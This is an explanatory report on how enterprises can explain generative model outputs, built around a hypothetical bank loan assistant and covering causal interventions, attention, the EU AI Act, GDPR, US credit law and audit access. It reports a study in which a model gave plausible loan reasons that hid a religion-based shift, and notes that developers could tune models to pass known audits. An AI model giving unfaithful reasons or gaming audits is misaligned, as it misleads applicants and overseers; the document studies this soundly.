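# Explaining generative model outputs in enterprises: transparency, causal interventions and audit evidence

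## What it means to explain a generative model's output

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other content after training on many examples. Organisations use such models to answer customers, summarise files and draft decisions, and the people affected sometimes ask why a model produced a particular output. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output or kind of output. One way to find an explanation is to experiment by changing one thing the model works from, running it again and seeing what happens to the output.

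In a hypothetical example, a bank has built an assistant on an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. The assistant reads a loan applicant's file and two passages retrieved from the bank's lending policy, then drafts a memo for a loan officer. In 100 runs on the same file, it recommends "decline" 82 times and "approve" 18 times. The reason stated in the memo is low income, but the file also mentions a gap in the applicant's employment and a postcode. The officer, the applicant and the bank's auditor might all want to know whether low income is the real reason.

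### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far (the prompt, plus whatever the model has already written) it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, separates computing the distribution from sampling from it, which is the only step that involves chance.

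Suppose a memo has reached the words "The recommendation is to", and only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming next: "decline", with a logit of 2.0, and "approve", with 0.5. The probability of "decline" is 82% at a temperature of 1, 95% at 0.5 and 68% at 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which makes the model deterministic, at least approximately. Over a whole memo, each sampled token becomes part of the text on which later tokens depend, so a draft that opens with the employment gap may lead to a different recommendation from one that opens with the salary. The overall probability that a memo recommends declining is a total over all those paths.

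The logits come out of a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, a vector, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the running total once the attention part has gone in. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and copies in a correspondingly weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately, and often does the work of recalling facts. The numbers that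 these parts compute on a particular run are the activations. The model's weights, a different thing from attention weights despite the name, are the parameters that training has fixed, and they are the same for every applicant.

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps, with the text prompt guiding each step, so all parts of the picture take shape together. Others produce an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text.

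### Transparency, explanation and interpretation

Transparency means disclosing what a system is, how its makers built and tested it, and how the organisation uses it. A bank might publish the name of the model behind its assistant, the model's test results and the rule that a human officer signs every decision. These facts are the same for the applicants the assistant recommends and those it declines, so they cannot explain why a particular applicant got a "decline".

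Barez and colleagues contrast behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, with mechanistic interpretability, which examines activations and weights to find out how the model produces its output. Mechanistic interpretability does not always give the better explanation. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, a neural network is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone with the code can trace every operation in it, but doing so does not tell people what they actually want to know, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly. Similarly, a full printout of the arithmetic behind one memo would be of no use to the loan officer.

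The bank can test whether the postcode mattered by changing it and counting the declines, without looking inside the model. It needs the internals to find out how the postcode had its effect, or whether the same thing would happen on files unlike any it has tested. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical behaviour on a test set can be running quite different computations. They also concede that mechanistic work takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, and that its results are often incomplete.

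### Plausible and faithful explanations

The reason in the memo is plausible because banks do decline loans over low income, and a loan officer would probably accept it without questioning it. It is faithful only if income actually produced the recommendation. The current definition of faithfulness, given in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. A fluent and persuasive explanation can be completely unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) traces the gap between plausibility and faithfulness to the way developers train language models, and concludes that the explanations these models give of their own answers are plausible by default.

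Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had language models act as loan officers on up to 2,500 synthetic applications, each in two versions that were meant to differ in one attribute. In one pair, the only difference was one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, released by Anthropic in 2025, rejected one version and approved the other. Its written reasoning did not cite religion in either case. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of the two answers would have found nothing odd in it.

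One flipped pair proves little, since a model that samples its words can give different answers on an identical file. The claim rests on all 2,500 applications, across which the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in a million tries. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. The effect is small, and some doubt remains about its cause, because another language model wrote the variations and such edits can change more than the intended attribute. A quality check rejected 42% of the candidate attributes. Still, the debt-to-income ratio was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference in decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

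Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions. The thesis notes that the results can vary across tasks and models. An explanation can also be partly faithful. Low income may well have pushed the bank's assistant towards "decline" while the postcode pushed it further. In that case, the memo is accurate about income but omits the postcode's influence, which the applicant would most want to know about.

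### What a causal intervention measures

A causal intervention is a deliberate change to one input or internal value, with everything else held fixed, followed by a measurement of the change in output. Its effect is the outcome with the change minus the outcome without it:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{decline} \mid do(\text{change})) - P(\text{decline} \mid do(\text{no change}))$$

The *do* notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes. If the bank deleted the sentence about the employment gap, ran the assistant another 100 times and counted 60 declines, the estimated effect would be 60 − 82, or −22 percentage points. A difference of three or four points would mean little, since another 100 runs on the untouched file could easily give 78 or 86 declines.

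"Everything else" covers the model version, the temperature, the two policy passages and the rest of the file. Whether it also covers the random draws is disputed. Chatzi and colleagues, and Ravfogel and colleagues, hold that asking what an output would have been under a different prompt means reusing the randomness of the original run, which requires control of the sampling code. Beckers argues that the original run holds no information about what a different prompt would have produced, so one should run the new prompt often enough to estimate the distribution of its outputs. He adds that reusing the randomness pulls the new output towards the old one, which is unhelpful when trying to find changes to the prompt that change the output.

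Beckers's procedure is the practical one for the bank because anyone who can query the model can follow it. But its result shows how often this file gets a "decline", so it supports only a probabilistic claim about the single memo the officer read.

The bank's year of old memos cannot show on their own what caused the assistant's recommendations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit with Pearl's "causal ladder". The ladder has three rungs, from lowest to highest: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether, for this particular input, changing A would have changed B. Evidence for one rung is not enough to support claims on the rung above. The old memos might show that applicants with an employment gap get "decline" far more often than others. But people with gaps also tend to have lower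 incomes, and the pattern would look much the same if the assistant ignored the gap and responded to income alone. Income would then be a confounder, something that goes along with the suspected cause and itself drives the outcome. Deleting the gap while leaving the income figure unchanged distinguishes the two explanations.

### Why attention weights do not settle the matter

Attention weights are observations, so they belong on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation, even though they seem more authoritative because they come from inside the model. If a head puts a large weight on the postcode just as the model writes "decline", an experiment is still needed to show that the postcode affected the output.

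Attention weights are also hard to interpret. A weight measures how much a head copies from a position, but not what the copied material contains or whether any later layer uses it. After the first layer, the vector at the postcode's position already contains material from earlier words. It is also unclear which weight to look at, since a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters has 28 layers of 24 heads, and so 672 weights for every pair of tokens. And because each head's weights must add up to one, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Usually that is the first token, often a marker with no meaning of its own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a 15-billion-parameter model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

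The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output goes back to smaller models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could yield equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to call any one pattern the reason for a prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded, more mildly, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), such findings led researchers to move from observing attention heads to removing them to see what stops working.

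*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) is a more recent test of the idea on models that generate text. The experiment raised the attention that small models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. If attention measured importance, predictions should have shifted accordingly. There was no effect in two models, there were signs of harm in a third, and gains and losses cancelled out in a fourth. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the Llama results rest on two random seeds each, and the 16–24% increase was measured at short distances, whereas the null results are for longer ones.

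Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, replaced individual tokens in a prompt, recorded how much the answer changed, and tested which attention-based scores predicted the change. Two popular scores, attention rollout and attention flow, add up all the routes by which information could travel from a token to the answer, and both mostly tracked how early the token appeared. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of their content. This is mostly because earlier tokens have more routes to the answer. Through 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

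Jin and colleagues' own score, which follows only the strongest single route, did much better. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.52 to 0.68 (1 would be perfect agreement), which is respectable given that two random replacements of the same token agreed with each other only at 0.59 to 0.71. Attention therefore seems to carry some information about causes. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that attention does explain outputs once its effective part is isolated. But Jin and colleagues could only find out which score to trust by running the replacements, and they did so in a much simpler setting than a loan memo, with models of at most 4 billion parameters, prompts of at most 307 tokens and one-token answers. The bank could reasonably use attention to pick out parts of the prompt that may have influenced the output, but it would then have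 to test them.

### Where to intervene

The bank can make its change in four places, including the prompt and the retrieved documents. In the prompt, it can delete the employment gap or change the postcode. The Stanford AI Lab counts even a prompt change as a proper causal intervention, on a model with just two variables, input and output. In the retrieved documents, the bank can withhold one of the two policy passages or replace it.

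If the model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, the bank can also rewrite or remove a step and let the model continue from there. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the text unchanged but blocks the model's access to one earlier step, by setting the attention weights on that step to zero and scaling up the rest. The block is only approximate, because later steps already contain information from the blocked one.

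The last place is the internal activations. The Stanford post illustrates this with a toy network that adds three numbers, so that 1, 3 and 5 give 9. Suppose someone suspects that the network adds the first two numbers first and stores the subtotal, 4, at a certain spot. To test this, they run the network on 4, 5 and 6, copy the value at that spot (9, if the guess is right), and insert it into the run on 1, 3 and 5. The output should then be 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is one piece of evidence for the guess, which is fully confirmed only if the prediction holds for all inputs.

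Researchers call this kind of swap activation patching when it is done on a language model. The bank could copy activations from a run on a file with no employment gap into a run on the real file and see whether "decline" becomes less likely. It can do this only because it has the model's weights. A bank that rented its model through a provider's ordinary text interface could only change the input text.

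## Deciding what has to be explained, and to whom

Before running any experiment on its assistant, the bank has to know which question the experiment should answer. The applicant, the loan officer and the bank's supervisors are legally entitled to different information. The rules on transparency for generative models amount to duties to describe the system, to make its outputs interpretable to the people who use them, and to explain a decision to the person affected.

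### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the bank, which built its assistant itself, is both provider and deployer. The company that released the underlying open-weight model is that model's provider. If the bank had bought a finished assistant from a vendor, the vendor would be responsible for the technical documentation, but the bank would still have to give the applicant her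 explanation.

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include the uses listed in Annex III. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that evaluating people's creditworthiness is one of those uses. Article 6(3) exempts some tools that only prepare a decision for a human, but not systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate matters such as a person's finances. The bank's assistant almost certainly does this when it assesses an applicant's income and employment history for a memo.

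### Describing the system

The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation containing the information listed in Annex IV of the AI Act. The list starts with the system's intended purpose, provider and version (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Annex IV*). Point 2(b) adds the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, and the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people concerned (SpringLex, *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)*).

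The general logic of a traditional credit scorecard, which adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, nearly explains each decision. Anyone with the scorecard and the file can work out the result by hand. The general logic of the bank's assistant would be something like "a language model reads the file and two policy passages and predicts a memo token by token". That description is accurate but the same for every applicant, so it doesn't explain any one decision. Whether an analysis of the model's internal circuits could satisfy point 2(b) is a question about audit evidence. The part about design choices is more immediately useful. If the bank's designers left the postcode in the file, they have to write down why, and a reviewer can use their answer to decide what to test.

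Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. Under Annex XI, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must document, among other things, how they trained the model, what they designed it to optimise for, where the training data came from and how much computing they used. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

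The bank may get less documentation under Article 53 than it expects. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, do not have to write either set of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. So a bank that can inspect every weight of its model may have no documents from the developer about how it was trained, while a bank that rents a closed model may have the documents but no access to the weights.

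Article 50 requires something more basic, that people know when they are dealing with AI, and complying with it does not give the applicant a reason. Its duties cover interactive systems and the marking and labelling of generated content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to make their output machine-detectable.

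Providers differ widely in what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford, has scored developers since 2023 on 100 indicators, including training data, computing, model properties and use after release. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and that many companies still do not share basic facts such as a model's size. Growing secrecy may not explain all of that fall, because the 2025 edition changed some questions and included newly scored companies. The index measures what developers disclose about their models, not whether anyone can explain a particular output.

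### Making outputs interpretable to the people who use them

Under *Article 13* of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. These must describe any technical features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not oblige a provider to build one.

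Under Article 14(4)(c), the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the human overseer, here the loan officer, correctly interpret its output, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. Point 2(e) of Annex IV, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, connects the two articles by requiring the documentation to assess the oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its output.

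These provisions require valuable information, but less than an explanation. Suppose the bank showed the officer that the assistant recommended "decline" in 82 of 100 runs on this file. She would learn that the assistant could have recommended the opposite, and she might read the file more carefully, but she would not learn why it recommended "decline". The bank could also show her the two policy passages the assistant retrieved. Checking the memo against them would help her judge whether the recommendation is sound, but not whether the stated reason produced it.

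In Article 13, "correct" applies to the instructions for use, and in Article 14, "correctly" applies to the officer's interpretation of the output. Neither article sets a standard for an explanation that the system itself supplies, such as the reason stated in the memo. An officer who takes an unfaithful reason at face value is misinterpreting the output, so one can argue that the provider has to warn her. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on an inference from the text, and neither article indicates how often a stated reason may be wrong before the system fails the requirement.

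Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the obligations of their providers and deployers. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties to write the Annex IV documentation and to keep logs are also postponed, because they belong to the same part of the Act.

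### What authorities may ask for

A supervisor checking a high-risk system can demand the technical documentation. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also get it indirectly, for example when an equality body is investigating whether the bank's use of postcodes disadvantages an ethnic group. Under the amended Article 77, such a body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, the national authority that enforces the Act, which obtains the documents from the bank if necessary.

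Documents may not be enough, because a bank that never tested the postcode's effect will have no document on it. In that case, Article 77(3) lets the equality body ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system. Such a test could be a causal intervention on the postcode, and this is the closest the Act comes to providing for one.

The European Parliament and Council also made it easier for a bank to do such testing itself. The new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A bank would therefore normally start with a test on invented applications, like the one in which Arcuschin and colleagues varied a sentence about religion. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but explicitly creates no obligation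 to look for bias.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 is the only provision of the AI Act that gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain what the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* calls "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

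The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended *Article 113* makes that the general date of application, and none of its exceptions covers Article 86. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 86. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had already given 2 August 2026 as the date in a consumer manual before the Omnibus existed.

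It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet, because the rule that makes Annex III systems "high-risk" is in Article 6, which belongs to the postponed part of the Act. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the list exists whether or not Article 6 applies.

The other obstacle, Article 111(2), is harder to get around. As amended, it provides that "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Taken literally, this exempts the bank's current assistant from Article 86 as well, possibly permanently. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the high-risk obligations that start in December 2027, in which case Article 86 would still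 apply. Only a court can settle which reading is correct. The wording supports the literal one, but the narrow one avoids the odd result that a right in force since August 2026 covers no existing system.

Even where Article 86 applies, the bank can meet its wording without knowing much about the model. The bank has to explain the loan officer's decision and the system's part in it. It might write: "An AI system drafted a recommendation to decline, and a loan officer reviewed and adopted it. The main elements were your income and the amount requested." This letter is clear, and most readers would find it meaningful, but it would read the same if the postcode had been the deciding factor in the recommendation. Article 86 requires the explanation to be clear and meaningful to the reader, but not faithful to the model.

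BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European federation of consumer organisations, argues for a stricter reading. The right exists so that people can challenge decisions, so the explanation must contain whatever a person needs to recognise a breach, such as biased data or a missing human check. On this reading, the letter above would be inadequate if it concealed a possibly discriminatory influence. The argument is good, but BEUC is an interest group, and it asks for official guidelines because it fears that Article 86 will otherwise become a formality.

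### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already protects some applicants. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc published a contribution arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason, as it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The natural division is that the GDPR covers decisions made by machine alone, while Article 86 covers decisions in which a human relied on a machine.

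The GDPR right may apply even though the bank's officer signs every decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the bank's officers adopt nearly every recommendation the assistant makes, an applicant could argue that the assistant's memo is likewise an automated decision.

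The Court explained what the right involves in C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be sufficient. A company that claims trade secrecy has to submit the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

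This is closer to a requirement of faithfulness than anything in Article 86, because the explanation must describe the procedure "actually" applied, not a plausible alternative. BEUC argues that the ruling should govern Article 86 too, because both provisions use the word "meaningful" and the Court derived the content of the right from its purpose. However, the ruling gives no method for checking an explanation. The case also concerned an automated credit assessment, where someone at the company could in principle look up how each item of data counted, which nobody can do with a language model.

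The Court also said that, for profiling of the kind at issue, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the bank can produce one by causal intervention.

Suppose the bank raises the income in the applicant's file by €500 a month and the declines fall from 82 to 30 in 100 runs (invented figures). It could then tell her that the assistant would probably have recommended approval if she had earned €500 more a month. She can understand this explanation, check it against her circumstances and perhaps act on it. It is also more likely to be true than the reason in the memo, because it is based on an experiment.

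Suppose also that changing only the postcode reduces the declines from 82 to 64. The statement about income is still true but incomplete. The ruling contains no rule about which variations a company must try or which results it must pass on. It also does not cover outputs that vary from run to run, for which "a different result" can only mean a different probability. The Court left it to the national court to decide whether an explanation is sufficient, so a company cannot assume that one convenient counterfactual will always be enough.

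### Reasons for denying credit in the United States

American law requires a narrower but more exact explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that turns down an applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the statute, requires the principal reasons. Citing internal policy or her failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

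The law therefore sets a standard of fidelity, but only for which factors mattered. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form, would be a lawful answer if income was in fact a principal reason, but not if the bank had picked it only because it was the most respectable item on the list. In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a creditor from giving specific reasons, and that ticking a box on the sample form is not enough if the box does not reflect the real reason. The circulars are only guidance. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on whether the circulars remain in force.

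It is less clear whose reasons count when a person decides with a model's help. When a person exercises judgement, the reasons under the commentary are the factors in the applicant's record that they actually reviewed. If the officer read the memo, agreed that the income was too low and declined the loan, then low income was her reason, and a notice giving that reason is accurate. But the assistant may have recommended "decline" partly because of the postcode, and she might have approved the loan without that recommendation. The more she relies on the memo, the more the accuracy of the notice depends on how faithfully the memo reports the model's reasons. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a lender that copied the model's stated reason into a notice could have given the applicant a convincing explanation that cited the wrong factor.

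### Model risk guidance for American banks

Bank supervisors also want to know whether a bank understands and controls the models it uses. For fifteen years, a letter called SR 11-7 set out what American supervisors expected. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

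The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence, out of the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, explains that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance's principles for validating models therefore cover the conventional credit score that the bank's assistant reads in the file, but not the assistant itself, which is more complex and less well understood.

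The exclusion matters less than it might seem because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the OCC states that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The same bulletin withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request does not itself create a duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no exception for generative models, so an American bank can owe an applicant accurate reasons for a decision without having any supervisory guidance on how to find them.

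### What people want to know

People may want something different from what the law entitles them to. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy, between October 2025 and April 2026. All three groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

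The survey also asked about 13 features, ranging from plain-language explanations, confidence indicators and source citations to independent audits and ways to seek redress. For each feature, Smith and colleagues converted its average importance to a 0–100 scale and subtracted the percentage of respondents who said a tool they used had it. The gaps were substantially larger for users than for builders.

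The size of a gap is hard to interpret because it compares a rating of importance with a percentage of people, which are different kinds of quantity, and because the calculation excluded everyone who was unsure whether a feature existed. Users who have never found the documentation may also report that something is missing when the company published it long ago, though the effect on them is much the same. The samples were not random either, since the researchers recruited the policymakers largely through their own contacts. The direction of the result is still believable, and it fits earlier work that Smith and colleagues cite, in which technical people designed explanations for other technical people.

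More detail does not always help. Their review includes earlier findings that dense information about a model can overload non-technical users, and that popular visualisation tools gave even data scientists a false sense of security. In the survey's scenarios, priorities also changed with the situation, so the bank cannot tell what someone needs from their job title alone. The applicant may want to know what she could change before applying again, or whether the bank treated her unfairly. Only the second question requires a test of the postcode.

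### The loan case

None of these rules specifies how to establish that an explanation is faithful. They don't set a minimum number of runs, list the factors to vary or define a tolerable error rate. The table shows what each person could ask about the bank's assistant. Some rows assume the bank is subject to EU law, and others assume American law.

| Who asks | What they may ask | What kind of answer satisfies the rule | Must the answer be faithful? |
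|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in the EU, under the GDPR, if the decision counts as automated | How did the processing of my data lead to this result? | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied, possibly showing how different data would have changed the result | It must concern the procedure actually applied, but there is no test of accuracy |
| Applicant in the EU, under Article 86, if it covers the system | What part did the assistant play, and what were the main elements of the decision? | A clear and meaningful statement from the bank | The article sets no standard |
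| Applicant in the US, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Why did you decline my application? | The specific principal reasons, without an account of how each one counted | Yes, as to which factors mattered, but no method of checking |
| Loan officer, under Articles 13 and 14, from December 2027 | How should I read this recommendation? | Correct instructions for use, and whatever interpretation tools are available | No explicit standard for the reason stated in a memo |
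| EU supervisor, under Annex IV, from December 2027 | How does the system work, and why did you build it this way? | Documentation of the general logic, design choices and oversight measures | No standard for explaining a single output |
| Equality body in the EU, under Article 77 | Does the system discriminate? | Existing documents, or technical testing if they are not enough | No standard, though testing would measure what the system does |
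| US bank supervisor, under SR 26-2 | How do you manage the risks of this model? | None set, because the guidance excludes generative AI | Not applicable |

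## Securing the access and records an explanation needs

Before running any experiment, the bank has to find out which parts of the system it can access and what it has stored about the run it wants to explain. It can't change the postcode in a loan file unless it kept the file, and replacing an activation requires access to the model's internals.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). With "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any procedure on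 the model, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the provider developed and deployed the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

| Access | What the bank or its auditor gets | Interventions it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Changing the prompt or the retrieved documents. Rewriting a reasoning step, if the interface shows the full reasoning and accepts an edited version |
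| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | The same changes, with a direct reading of how the probability of "decline" moves |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the provider's servers | All of the above, plus removing or replacing activations, blocking attention and fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same as de facto white-box access, on the bank's own machines and for as long as it keeps a copy |
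| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | None on its own, but it helps in choosing what to change |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. They add that many black-box methods of counterfactual explanation are misleading because they do not reliably identify which inputs caused an output. This criticism applies less to a direct experiment, such as changing only the postcode and counting the declines. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice.

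### What a commercial service provides

If the bank had instead rented a closed model through a commercial API (the interface its software uses to send requests to the provider), it would have black-box access plus whatever else the provider chose to return.

Token probabilities would be a useful addition. The bank could read the 82% for "decline" from a single run, when the memo reaches "The recommendation is to", although the figure would hold only for the text written up to that point. Providers do not always supply token probabilities. According to an error message a developer quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, they are unavailable for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, though the same developer did get some from GPT-5.1. According to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally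 accept no sampling settings either, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off. These are developers' own tests, so the bank would have to check the model it rents.

Fixed versions are available, but they expire. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down one dated version, gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, on 1 April 2027. If an applicant complained in May 2027 about a memo from March, the bank could no longer run the model that generated it. Undated names are riskier because the provider decides which model they refer to. For example, OpenAI's model guide says that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to gpt-5.6-sol.

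The bank should therefore record the model name returned with each response. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) did this for 1,200 calls to six services, but the returned name did not always identify a version. For example, requests for "mistral-large-latest" returned that same name. The services also did not disclose their default sampling settings, so the paper records them as unknown.

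A commercial service may also hide the reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reasoning text its API returns is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and many models omit even the summary by default. The bank therefore cannot rewrite a step in the original reasoning to test its effect on the answer. Editing the summary would not be an equivalent test, because the model did not produce its answer from the summary.

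### Contracts and supervised access

A bank with enough bargaining power could ask for better terms, such as token probabilities on request, or access to an old model version for as long as applicants can dispute decisions made with it.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give an auditor much deeper access without handing over the weights. The provider could run the auditor's procedures on its own servers through a research interface. In one proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data that they can fully access, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones. Auditors could also work on site in a secure room, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing would protect the provider's secrets.

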